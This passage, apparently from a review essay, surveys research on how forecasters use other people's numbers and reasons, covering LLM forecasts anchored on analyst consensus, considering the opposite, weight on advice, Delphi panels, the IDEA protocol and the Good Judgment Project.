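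*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, by the company Vaticinus Research (2026), reached a harsher conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimates that leading models add almost no information to the price of a heavily traded market, and that larger models do no better. On the one round with human data, it estimates that superforecasters add at least ten times as much as the models. The analysis came out in June, a month before the parity finding, and relies on the same 2024 superforecaster round that Good Judgment considers out of date.

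### Starting from the analysts' consensus

A study of company earnings shows that how a model has to use a forecast can matter, as well as whether it sees one. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open-weight models to predict companies' earnings per share for the next quarter, using the text of their quarterly reports, financial data and a summary of professional analysts' forecasts. In one version, the models gave a forecast directly. In the other, they started from the analysts' average and gave only an adjustment of at most 3 in either direction. The prompt told them to keep the adjustment near zero unless the evidence was strong.

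Both versions gave the models the consensus, so the test measured the effect of making them start from it. Their forecasts moved closer to the analysts', as the share that fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts rose from 41.1% to 59.5%. The models' forecasts also became less accurate, with mean absolute error rising by 10.798.

The direction of that result is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit. If the error is on the same scale as the adjustments, the analysts' average forecast must have been off by a mean of at least 7.8, which is implausibly large for earnings per share in dollars. A few extreme cases, or a mismatch of units, may account for much of the increase. Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to extreme cases. Starting from the consensus did not significantly change how often the models beat the median analyst,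 but they beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often.

The models also spread further apart when they started from the consensus. Their average positions among the analysts ranged from the 37th to the 49th percentile when they forecast directly, and from the 30th to the 75th when they started from the consensus. The range widened because the models adjusted the consensus in different directions and by different amounts. They were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might make better adjustments.

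## What opposing reasons do to a single forecaster

A forecaster who sees only her rivals' numbers can learn that she may be wrong, but not why. Reasons for an opposing forecast might show her the mistake. The earliest evidence that this could work comes from experiments without rivals, in which people had to argue against their own views.

### Arguing against oneself

People tend to be overconfident when they answer difficult general-knowledge questions. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarises earlier experiments in which people were typically right about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

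One possible explanation is that people have a fair sense of how much they know but translate it badly into numbers. An earlier training experiment gives this some support. People received feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions, and nearly all their improvement came after the first, as if they had just learned to state lower numbers. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content. Koriat and colleagues therefore tested a second explanation, that people settle on a tentative answer and then search their memories mostly for evidence that supports it.

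Their first experiment used questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each participant answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For another ten, participants first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rate the strength of each reason. Calibration improved markedly among the 68 people whose answers the researchers could use. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in forecasts of 90% or more. Participants' confidence seemed to depend on the amount and strength of the evidence they listed for their chosen answer, which fits the idea that people neglect evidence against their choice.

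The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way, then 30 more for which they wrote reasons after choosing an answer and before giving a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing supporting reasons had no effect, which suggests that people already think of them without being asked. Writing opposing reasons significantly improved calibration. Both groups had to write a reason, so extra effort alone can't explain the difference.

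Writing one supporting and one contradicting reason produced a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. When people gave both, the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one or cast doubt on it, and was seldom an independent point. People also found it hard to argue only against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written mostly or only supporting reasons, though that group's result remained significant when they were included.

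Across all three groups, the calibration part of the Brier score improved modestly, from about 0.015 on ordinary questions to about 0.011 on questions with reasons. That average includes two groups that gained little or nothing, so the effect of contradicting reasons must have been larger. The proportion of right answers rose only slightly. Most of the benefit was in calibration, as with the forecaster who changed every 90% to 70%, and there is little sign that people became better at telling which answers were right.

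Critics have questioned how much general-knowledge experiments reveal about overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson list the selective search for support as one of several proposed causes, and warn of serious methodological problems in the field. At least one question in the 1980 experiments was so misleading that only 32% of people had earlier got it right. Participants couldn't give a probability below 50%, so as a group they were bound to look overconfident on it. The choice of questions therefore affects how overconfident people appear overall, but it matters less for the comparison between groups, because the researchers matched the sets of questions for difficulty.

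The effect of an opposing argument also depends on how overconfident forecasters are to begin with. Suppose someone says 90% for events that happen 75% of the time. If an opposing argument brings her down to 80%, her expected Brier score improves by 0.02. If she says 70% for events that happen 70% of the time, the same ten-point cut worsens her expected score by 0.01. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that thousands of people forecast hundreds of events over three years, with confidence that roughly matched their accuracy. The organisers had designed the questions and the forecasters' interactions to improve forecasts, so ordinary forecasters may do worse. Still, an exercise that only lowers confidence would have helped these forecasters less than it helped the students in Oregon.

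### Considering the opposite

In two experiments reported in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, the researchers either told people to consider the opposite or used materials that made it more prominent. A likely reason for the result is that people who are searching selectively don't notice that they are doing it, so they see nothing to correct. The experiments measured bias in how people handled evidence, so they don't directly show that considering the opposite makes forecasts more accurate.

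The same technique works on other people's numbers. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer start from the theory that an anchor works by bringing to mind knowledge consistent with it. They gave experts an anchor in a realistic setting and found that it had less influence on those who listed arguments against it. So a forecaster might reduce her attachment to her own 75% by looking for reasons it is too high, and protect herself from a rival's 40% by looking for reasons it is too low. If she does only one, she may still be anchored by the other number.

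### What a real rival adds

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people for the dates of historical events. Some then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and give a second answer based on those new considerations. The average of the two answers was more accurate than the first answer alone, and the gain was larger than for people who estimated again without these instructions.

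Averaging two guesses can reduce the error even when the second guess is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1840 and someone first guesses 1850. Any second guess between 1810 and 1850 gives an average closer to the truth than the first guess. Even 1815, which is 25 years out, brings the average to 1832.5 and reduces the error from 10 years to 7.5. Averaging increases the error when the second guess is further off in the same direction, or more than three times as far off in the opposite direction.

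Herzog and Hertwig found that averaging with another person's answer helped more than averaging two of one's own. This is because averaging reduces error more when the errors are less correlated. If two estimates are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the expected squared error of their average is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either one. Two estimates by one person might have a correlation of 0.8, since they draw on the same memory and misconceptions, and averaging them would reduce the squared error by 10%. If the correlation with a stranger's estimate were 0.4, the reduction would be 30%.

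A rival can also supply facts. If a forecaster predicts a rate cut, a rival may have read a speech that she missed. An objection she thinks of herself adds nothing to what she knows about the central bank, so it should change her forecast only if she made a mistake in weighing what she already knew. Her own objection is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a competent rival's disagreement, because it is possible to think of an objection to almost any forecast.

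Reading a rival's objections may have another advantage over writing one's own. In the 1980 study, people who wrote one reason on each side tended to write objections that were secondary to the case for their own answer. A rival has no reason to go easy on that answer, but the reader can dismiss a rival's objections more easily than her own.

### How much weight people give to advice

Researchers measure how far someone follows advice by dividing her revision by the distance between her first forecast and the advice:

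weight on advice = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If the forecaster at 75% reads her rival's 40% and moves to 68%, she has moved 7 of a possible 35 points, so her weight on advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 means she kept her own forecast, 0.5 means she moved halfway to his, and 1 means she adopted his.

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates, and let them revise. People gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, and were less accurate than if they had averaged the two. In experiments of this kind, the average weight on advice is often around 0.3. For two unbiased, independent and equally accurate estimates, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 reduces it by 42%, so people who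 use that weight still get most of the benefit.

However, an average weight of 0.3 can result from very different behaviour. Everyone might move 30% of the way towards the advice, or three people in ten might copy it while the other seven ignore it.

When forecasts are probabilities, giving a rival's forecast a low weight can be correct. In the example where both forecasters started from 50% and had independent evidence, the justified forecast was 67%. To reach it, the forecaster at 75% should give her rival's forecast a weight of 0.24, and her rival at 40% should give hers a weight of 0.76. If both used 0.3, she would move slightly too far, to 64.5%, and he would stop much too soon, at 50.5%. Where such events happen only 20% of the time, the justified forecast was 89%, so her correct weight is about −0.4, which moves her away from her rival's forecast. An experimenter who compares everyone's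 weight with 0.5 would wrongly call her stubborn for using the correct weight in either case.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people favour their own opinions because they know their own reasons and can't see the adviser's. If that is right, we would expect people to give an adviser's number more weight when it comes with a rationale. But some rationales give readers good reason to give the number less weight, such as one that relies on a poll they have already seen or contains an obvious error. Ideally, seeing rationales would make readers vary the weight more from one piece of advice to the next, whether or not the average weight changed.

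Reading more can also make people overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people answered questions about a case study as they read it in four parts. They grew more confident with each part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The case study contained background about a person and no arguments against the reader's view. A forecaster who reads many rationales that mostly agree with her is in a similar position.

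### Similar and diverse rationales

An experiment from the Wharton School tested whether the variety of the rationales matters. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, analysed forecasts that 518 members of the public made in 2022 of figures such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the US poverty rate and the number of conflicts between non-state groups, one, two and 20 years ahead. Each person first gave forecasts and rationales alone. They then read those of five supposed team-mates, voted for the two most convincing rationales, and could revise their own forecasts.

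The team-mates were fictional, but Chen had adapted their forecasts and rationales from those of experts in a parallel tournament, editing them so that one set was more alike and the other more varied. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one set. The two sets were about equally long, but the similar rationales mentioned at most a quarter as many different themes as the varied ones. In a separate test, readers could tell the difference.

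Neither set significantly affected accuracy. The table gives the average absolute error of the one-year forecasts, the only ones whose outcomes were known.

| Forecast | Before seeing the team | After similar rationales | After diverse rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 4.12 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Economy | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Peace and war | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.15 |

People revised 9.71% of their forecasts after reading similar rationales, compared with 6.65% after reading diverse ones. Most of the difference came from the economic forecasts, and the difference was not significant for either of the other two subjects taken separately. The test also treated more than 4,000 opportunities to revise as independent, although each person had up to nine of them. If a few people made many of the revisions, the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks.

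Chen suggests that people may have updated partly to conform with a team that agreed. They might also have had a good reason to update, since five forecasts that all lie on the same side of one's own give a clearer reason to move than five scattered around it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the team-mates' numbers varied along with their rationales, and nobody saw similar numbers with diverse arguments.

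The lack of any effect on accuracy is easier to explain, because participants left about 92% of their forecasts unchanged after reading five rationales. Even if every revision had reduced a forecast's error by a fifth, the average error would have fallen by less than 2%. Many people seem to have paid more attention to the graph of past data than to the rationales. Forecasts for carbon dioxide clustered at 420 and 425, while the true figure was 418.22. Chen suspects that people were anchoring on the labels of the vertical axis, which went up to 425.

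The economic forecasts show why it is worth scoring the group's average forecast as well as each member's. After the revisions, the average forecast was 12.1 among people who had read similar rationales and 12.3 among those who had read diverse ones, and the outcome was 11.6. The similar-rationale group, which revised more, had the better average even though individual errors were almost the same in both groups. This difference could easily be luck, because there was only one outcome.

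The study has serious limits. Hundreds of people took part, but they forecast only three outcomes that had resolved, and the rationales were edited versions of what experts had written for another purpose. No group forecast a second time without seeing a team, so the experiment compares two kinds of exposure but can't measure the effect of exposure itself. The work is an undergraduate thesis that covers only the first year of a three-year project. Its teams may also have been too small to benefit from diversity. Chen cites an earlier study in which diversity among forecasters improved the accuracy of groups of about 25 and harmed that of groups of about five.

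### Whether the persuasive rationale is the accurate one

Readers who revise their forecasts benefit only if better forecasters tend to persuade them, and the danger is that accurate forecasters may not be believed. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025), a paper on persuasion and accuracy in geopolitical forecasts, is named after the prophet in Greek myth who was always right and never believed.

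Some cues that impress readers are poor guides to accuracy. Many people take a confident forecaster for an expert, but Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was very certain. According to *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a message with many arguments makes its author seem more expert, but also more intent on persuading.

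The rationales of accurate forecasters have some features in common. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to score tens of thousands of rationales from forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community. One measure was whether a rationale used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted when the last such launch was, which is a first step towards a base rate.

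The researchers also distinguished between two kinds of complexity in arguments. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting perspectives, which they associate with the word "however". Elaborative complexity means adding reasons for one side, which they associate with "moreover".

| Feature of a forecaster's rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, 2010–15 tournament |
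|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the 2019 tournament, elaborative complexity had a correlation of only 0.11, no better than the 0.12 for writing more words. This fits the 1980 result, in which people gained nothing from writing another reason for their own answer. Better forecasters stand out more for engaging with the other side than for adding to their own, which suggests that they may have less to gain from an opposing rationale, since they have often made the opposing case already.

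Persuasive arguments may look different. Freeborn and colleagues studied about 3,000 discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Replies were more likely to succeed if they made concessions or showed empathy, and less likely if they challenged the poster's assumptions. Replies that used logic, data or statistics also did slightly worse.

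Concession seems to be a feature of both persuasive and accurate reasoning, since someone who grants a point to the other side is weighing conflicting views. The evidence on comparison classes is mixed. They had the strongest link with accuracy in the larger set of tournament data, but they are the sort of evidence that was slightly less persuasive on Reddit. The two settings differ a great deal, because people on the forum mostly argue about opinions that no outcome will settle, while forecasters are scored and may care more about data. Reddit posters with entrenched views may also attract more direct challenges, which would make challenges look less effective than they are.

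*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* offers a more direct comparison, though in a very different task. Three AI models debated the condition of plants in photographs. One of the less accurate models changed another's verdict 324 times and almost never revised its own.

A reader who ignored persuasiveness and looked for base rates and conflicting considerations would judge any single rationale only a little better. The use of comparison classes has a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and the researchers found this correlation by averaging each person's rationales over many questions. Forecasters can also learn to write in the approved way without becoming much more accurate. In one part of the tournament, organisers judged some forecasters on how well their rationales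 followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this made rationales about 21 words longer but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the effect of the training itself.

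## Whether reasons add anything to a Delphi panel

The Delphi method combines experts' opinions without letting the experts meet. Members of a panel answer a questionnaire in private, read an anonymous summary of each other's answers, and answer again. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s for defence forecasting, and companies, governments and medical researchers now use it too. Delphi is well suited to testing what reasons contribute, because the organiser can give one panel a summary with only numbers and another panel a summary that also includes reasons.

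### How a Delphi round works

Suppose an organiser asks ten economists how likely a country is to default on its debt within five years. Each economist gives a probability, and perhaps a rationale, before seeing anyone else's, so early answers can't anchor later ones. The organiser then sends everyone a summary without names. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, the summary can contain individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. Often it gives the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The economists then answer again. The organiser can repeat the process until the answers stop changing much, and takes the mean or median of the last round as the panel's forecast.

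In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains how these features are meant to correct three faults of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, though how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity reduces that influence. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the group or its members and has no bearing on the question, so the organiser's summary leaves it out. People also feel pressure to agree. A Delphi panel doesn't have to agree, because the organiser calculates its answer from everyone's final opinions.

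These safeguards limit the influence of particular people, but panelists can still be swayed by the majority. An economist who gave 60% and learns that the median is 20% doesn't know who gave the lower forecasts, but she can see that at least half the panel did.

### Why the second round should be better

In 1968 Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. They then saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and answered again. The group's median improved on 89 of 220 questions, worsened on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

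Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answers, and "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so the swingers improved the group's mean by moving towards the other answers. The least accurate people in Becker's networks improved the mean in the same way.

The size of the gain is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the share of the panel that holds out, *H* the holdouts' mean and *S* the swingers' mean, and suppose the swingers move a fraction *w* of the way to the group's mean. Then

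change in the group's mean = *w* × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (*H* − *S*)

Suppose half the panel holds out at 80% and the other half starts at 40%, so the group's mean is 60%. If the second half moves halfway to the mean, to 50%, the mean rises to 65%. The gap between the two halves shrinks by 10 points, from 40 to 30, while the panel's forecast moves by only 5. Further rounds of the same kind would bring the mean closer to 80% but never past it. If the people at 40% are the holdouts instead, one round lowers the mean to 55%.

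This mechanism explained only part of the improvement in Dalkey's data. After the second round, whole groups beat their holdouts more often than before, which couldn't have happened if the swingers had only drifted towards the group's mean. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also made larger changes. Dalkey inferred that the second round brought out knowledge people had not used in the first.

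However, the median pulled panellists' answers much more strongly than the truth did. For a given spread of answers, groups made larger errors in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. This fits the definition of herding, and it could be especially harmful when one panellist has rare information, because her answer is likely to be far from the median, where the pull is strongest.

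The theory also works only if the better-informed panellists are the ones who hold firm. They may do so if they know they are better informed, but Dalkey's students were poor judges of this. The correlation between accuracy and a student's confidence or self-rated competence ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups. Subgroups of students who rated themselves highly were never more accurate than the whole group. The group's average rating was more useful, since groups made smaller errors on questions their members felt more confident about.

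Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panellist's confidence may reflect status rather than expertise. They argue that detailed reasoning would give panellists a better indication of the truth, so organisers should collect it and feed it back to the panel. Panellists who can read the reasons for a forecast don't have to rely on how confident the forecaster seems.

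### Whether Delphi beats a plain average

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups, whose members' answers are averaged without any exchange between them. Delphi groups were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Against groups that talked freely, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

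If Delphi were no better than averaging, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. But a count of wins doesn't measure how large the gains were, and it gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. It also doesn't show what caused the gains. When Delphi is compared with the average of a panel's own first answers, any improvement people make just by thinking again is counted as a benefit of Delphi.

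Dalkey tried to separate the two effects by asking some groups to answer the same 20 questions again without any feedback.

| What happened before the second answer | Questions improved | Unchanged | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours passed, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour passed, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| The group saw its median and quartiles | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Dalkey took these results as clear evidence that feedback was necessary. They point that way, but the differences between 8 and 9 improvements and between 5 and 9 setbacks could easily be chance. Panellists themselves often attribute their changes to further thought. Fish et al. (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that people in three Delphi surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common, with 482 responses, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 responses came from people who had considered somebody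 else's point of view, and 291 of those mentioned seeing other participants' scores.

Rowe and Wright doubted that the experiments had tested Delphi as its inventors intended it. A real panel should consist of experts who know different things and can explain their answers. In a typical laboratory version, students with much the same general knowledge answer almanac questions and see only the group's median answer. Experimenters had also failed to control features such as the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they received. Rowe and Wright thought Delphi might do better than the laboratory versions if it were run as intended.

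That is plausible, but it also means that the 12 wins support panels of real experts only indirectly. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published to accompany the review, notes that few studies had tested the method's validity and that these often left out the relevant conditions. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND 25 years earlier, was much harsher. It called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised people not to use it until experiments had established its principles.

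### Adding reasons to the numbers

In the 1968 series, Dalkey's team tested the effect of sharing reasons. In one group, students had to explain their second answers if these fell outside the middle half of the group's first answers. The experimenters summarised the explanations and gave them to everyone before the third round, along with the median and quartiles. A control group saw only the numbers. Its members also had to write reasons, but only in the third round, and nobody else read them.

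The reasons produced no extra improvement. Dalkey called this conclusion unequivocal, which is too strong because none of the changes in the experiment was statistically significant. In an earlier test without a control group, panels that exchanged reasons were most accurate in the second round and then became less accurate.

Dalkey suggested that this was because the students had been exchanging opinions. He thought "piling opinion on opinion" might soon stop helping, but that hard information could be different. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970) on two groups that answered 20 general-knowledge questions. When they added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount and people changed more of their answers.

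They also tested a way to reduce the pull of the median. They told each person only where his answer ranked in the group, without showing him the median and quartiles, so that he would know if he was unusually high or low but have no exact number to copy. This worked no better than the usual feedback.

Shared evidence may explain why a fact and a reason had different effects. If everyone estimates the number of telephones in Africa from the same vague idea of the continent's population and wealth, another student's reasoning mostly repeats what the reader has already considered, while a new fact adds evidence nobody has used. However, the experimenters chose a fact they knew to be true and relevant, whereas a panellist reading ten rationales has to find such a fact among mistakes and repetitions. The experiment therefore shows that people can use good information when they get it, but not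 how often rationales supply it.

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright made a more direct comparison, using economic and political forecasts. In one condition, people simply forecast again. In another they saw statistics about the group's forecasts, and in the third they read other people's reasons but saw no averages. Accuracy increased in all three conditions, even without feedback, so thinking again accounts for at least part of any gain.

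People changed their forecasts least when they read reasons, but their accuracy improved most. Their changes tended to be in the right direction, unlike the larger changes people made in the other two conditions. The size of the changes was therefore a poor measure of how much each form of feedback helped.

Best also found a benefit from reasons in a 1974 experiment. On just one of its two questions, a panel that saw reasons as well as the median and range was significantly more accurate than one that saw only the numbers.

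Reasons may not always make people revise their forecasts less. A 2005 study of advice from individuals found that people were much more likely to accept it when it came with reasons. An adviser's reasons come with a number the reader can adopt, whereas Rowe and Wright's panellists saw reasons instead of the group's average. Reasons might therefore lead people to give one person's advice more weight and also make them less likely to follow a crowd.

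### When the majority is always against you

The largest of these experiments used real forecasts and found no gain in accuracy. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, recruited 252 people online. Each answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave a rationale and a confidence level. They then read 6 to 18 answers with rationales, which the researchers had collected earlier from 30 other people, and could revise their own.

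In a real Delphi panel, everyone's second answer depends on everyone else's first, so each panel counts as one independent observation. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing panels of 5 with panels of 9 would normally take 840 people. If participants see prepared answers instead of one another's, each person counts as an independent observation, and 120 people are enough.

The researchers always arranged for two thirds of the other answers to contradict the participant's. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. About as many changes were from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so there was no net gain. Neither the number nor the variety of rationales significantly affected accuracy.

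The rationales may still have been useful. Most participants' first answers were right on eight of the ten questions, and opinion was evenly split on the other two. Suppose that 65 in 100 first answers were right. If people had changed their minds at random, about twice as many changes would have been for the worse as for the better. The numbers were in fact equal, so people with wrong answers were nearly twice as likely to switch as people with right ones. Something helped them tell when to change, and the rationales may have been part of it. The majority opinion could give no clue, because the researchers had set it against people who were right just as they had set it against people who were wrong.

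On most of these questions, at least, the majority in a real panel would have opposed mainly those who were wrong. The experiment therefore removed a source of information that Delphi normally provides. It also had no group that saw the answers without rationales and none that simply answered again, so it can't show what the rationales contributed. Yes-or-no answers also ruled out small revisions, since someone whose doubts had grown from 20% to 40% would still have given the same answer.

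Contrary to the usual theory of Delphi, people who were less confident at the start were no more likely to change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts had found that they were. People who scored highly on a test of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were the most likely to change, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than other people's.

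### Panels of real experts

Evidence from working panels is mostly about agreement, because many Delphi studies ask for judgements that no later event will prove right or wrong. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts only rationales and others rationales with summary statistics. The two groups changed their opinions to a similar degree. But in one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement changed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only rationales.

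Experts who learn of a complication they had overlooked may reasonably move in different directions, so falling agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether they were right to move. More experts dropped out of the group that saw statistics. If those with minority views were more likely to leave, as other research on Delphi suggests, the remaining members would have looked more united without anybody changing their mind. Every expert saw rationales, so the experiment tests the effect of adding statistics to them. It can't show what rationales add for a panel that already sees statistics. The experts wanted both and found the rationales somewhat more useful.

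*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed a much larger set of data on how experts respond to numbers alone. In five panels, a total of 628 mental health professionals judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of a patient's life and functioning was relevant to treating schizophrenia. They then saw what percentage of the panel had called each item relevant, and judged it again. They changed 11.2% of more than 100,000 ratings, and half of the professionals changed fewer than 8% of their own.

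When at least 75% of the panel had called an item relevant, that share usually rose in the next round; otherwise it usually fell. Barrios and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of consensus, but if most of the panel had already rejected an item, a further fall, say from 40% to 30%, means that the panel agrees more. The instructions may also explain part of the pattern, since they asked for as short a list as possible, which gave people a reason to drop items without strong support. No group rated the items again without feedback, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

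Experts in working panels therefore seem about as reluctant to change their minds as the people Bolger and colleagues recruited online, at least when choosing between two answers. Neither result shows whether either group should have been more willing to do so.

### How many rationales a panellist can use

Reasons take far longer to read than a median, so a large panel may produce more than its members can absorb. Rowe and Wright recommended panels of 5 to 20 people in 2001. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, looked for signs of overload in what appears to be the same experiment with 252 people and a constant opposing majority. The simulated panels had 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 members, including the participant.

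Participants rated the workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The median was 53, slightly below the typical score for video games, and it didn't rise significantly with panel size. At least 80% of participants rated their enjoyment and interest above the midpoint of the scale. Belton and colleagues conclude that panels of up to 19 do not overload or discourage their members.

People may have read less carefully in the largest panels. Among those who saw varied rationales, the average time for the whole task fell from 58 minutes in panels of 13 to 50 minutes in panels of 16 and 47 in panels of 19, though there was more to read. The researchers suggest that these participants had switched to a simpler way of handling the material. But participants in panels of 10 averaged only 35 minutes, and individual times varied so widely that the pattern may be partly noise. Interest and enjoyment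 also peaked in panels of 13.

The experiment provides little evidence about how many different arguments a person can use. Even the varied sets contained only three distinct rationales for each answer, reworded several times for the larger panels. Someone in a panel of 19 therefore read 18 rationales but at most six different arguments on each question. Eighteen separate arguments would have been much harder to weigh. An organiser with a large panel could merge the duplicates, but should still tell readers how many people gave each argument and whether they relied on the same source.

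### Letting the panel talk

Delphi's designers excluded discussion because they thought it did harm, but their evidence was weak. In one of Dalkey's experiments, two groups of five students answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant.

An experiment by Campbell, which Dalkey describes, produced a clearer result on real forecasts. Teams of graduate students predicted 16 economic indices, some using Delphi and others using their own methods. The Delphi teams were more accurate on 13 indices and the other teams on 2. Campbell then brought the teams together to discuss some of the indices. Discussion made the Delphi teams' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other teams' forecasts in six of nine. The Delphi forecasts had less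 room for improvement, so this doesn't show that discussion is harmful in itself.

Later researchers put discussion back between two rounds of private estimates. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") came out of work at the University of Melbourne for a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community. Each member first researches the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses the evidence. A facilitator encourages members to explain their differences but doesn't ask them to agree. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

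Discussion risks making everyone's errors more alike. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) examined this with forecasts of geopolitical events in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*. Group members became only modestly less independent, and the groups' gain in accuracy made up for it.

The repliCATS project adapted the protocol to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle et al., 2023), five groups of five people assessed 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The participants classified 84% of them correctly, but with so few findings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The figure also doesn't measure calibration, because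 it counts only which side of 50% a forecast falls on, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit when a finding replicates.

Participants who considered a wider range of reasons made more accurate judgements. Accuracy was similarly linked to weighing conflicting views in the intelligence tournaments, and the cause is unclear in both cases. Considering more reasons may improve a forecast, or people who already know more may have more reasons to give.

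## Discussion in forecasting tournaments: better teams, and experts who did not move

A Delphi panel usually finishes after a few rounds, but people in a forecasting tournament can argue about the same questions for months while the organisers score their forecasts as outcomes become known. In the best-known tournament, people who worked in teams forecast more accurately than people who worked alone. Some of the same researchers later ran another tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for months about the risk of human extinction and barely influenced each other.

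### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The questions ranged from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on its own forecasters.

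In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues describe how the project randomly assigned people in its first year to work alone, to work alone but see what the rest of the crowd believed, or to join teams of about 15 who communicated through a website. The researchers also randomly assigned people to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests to enter, so they were not typical of the public.

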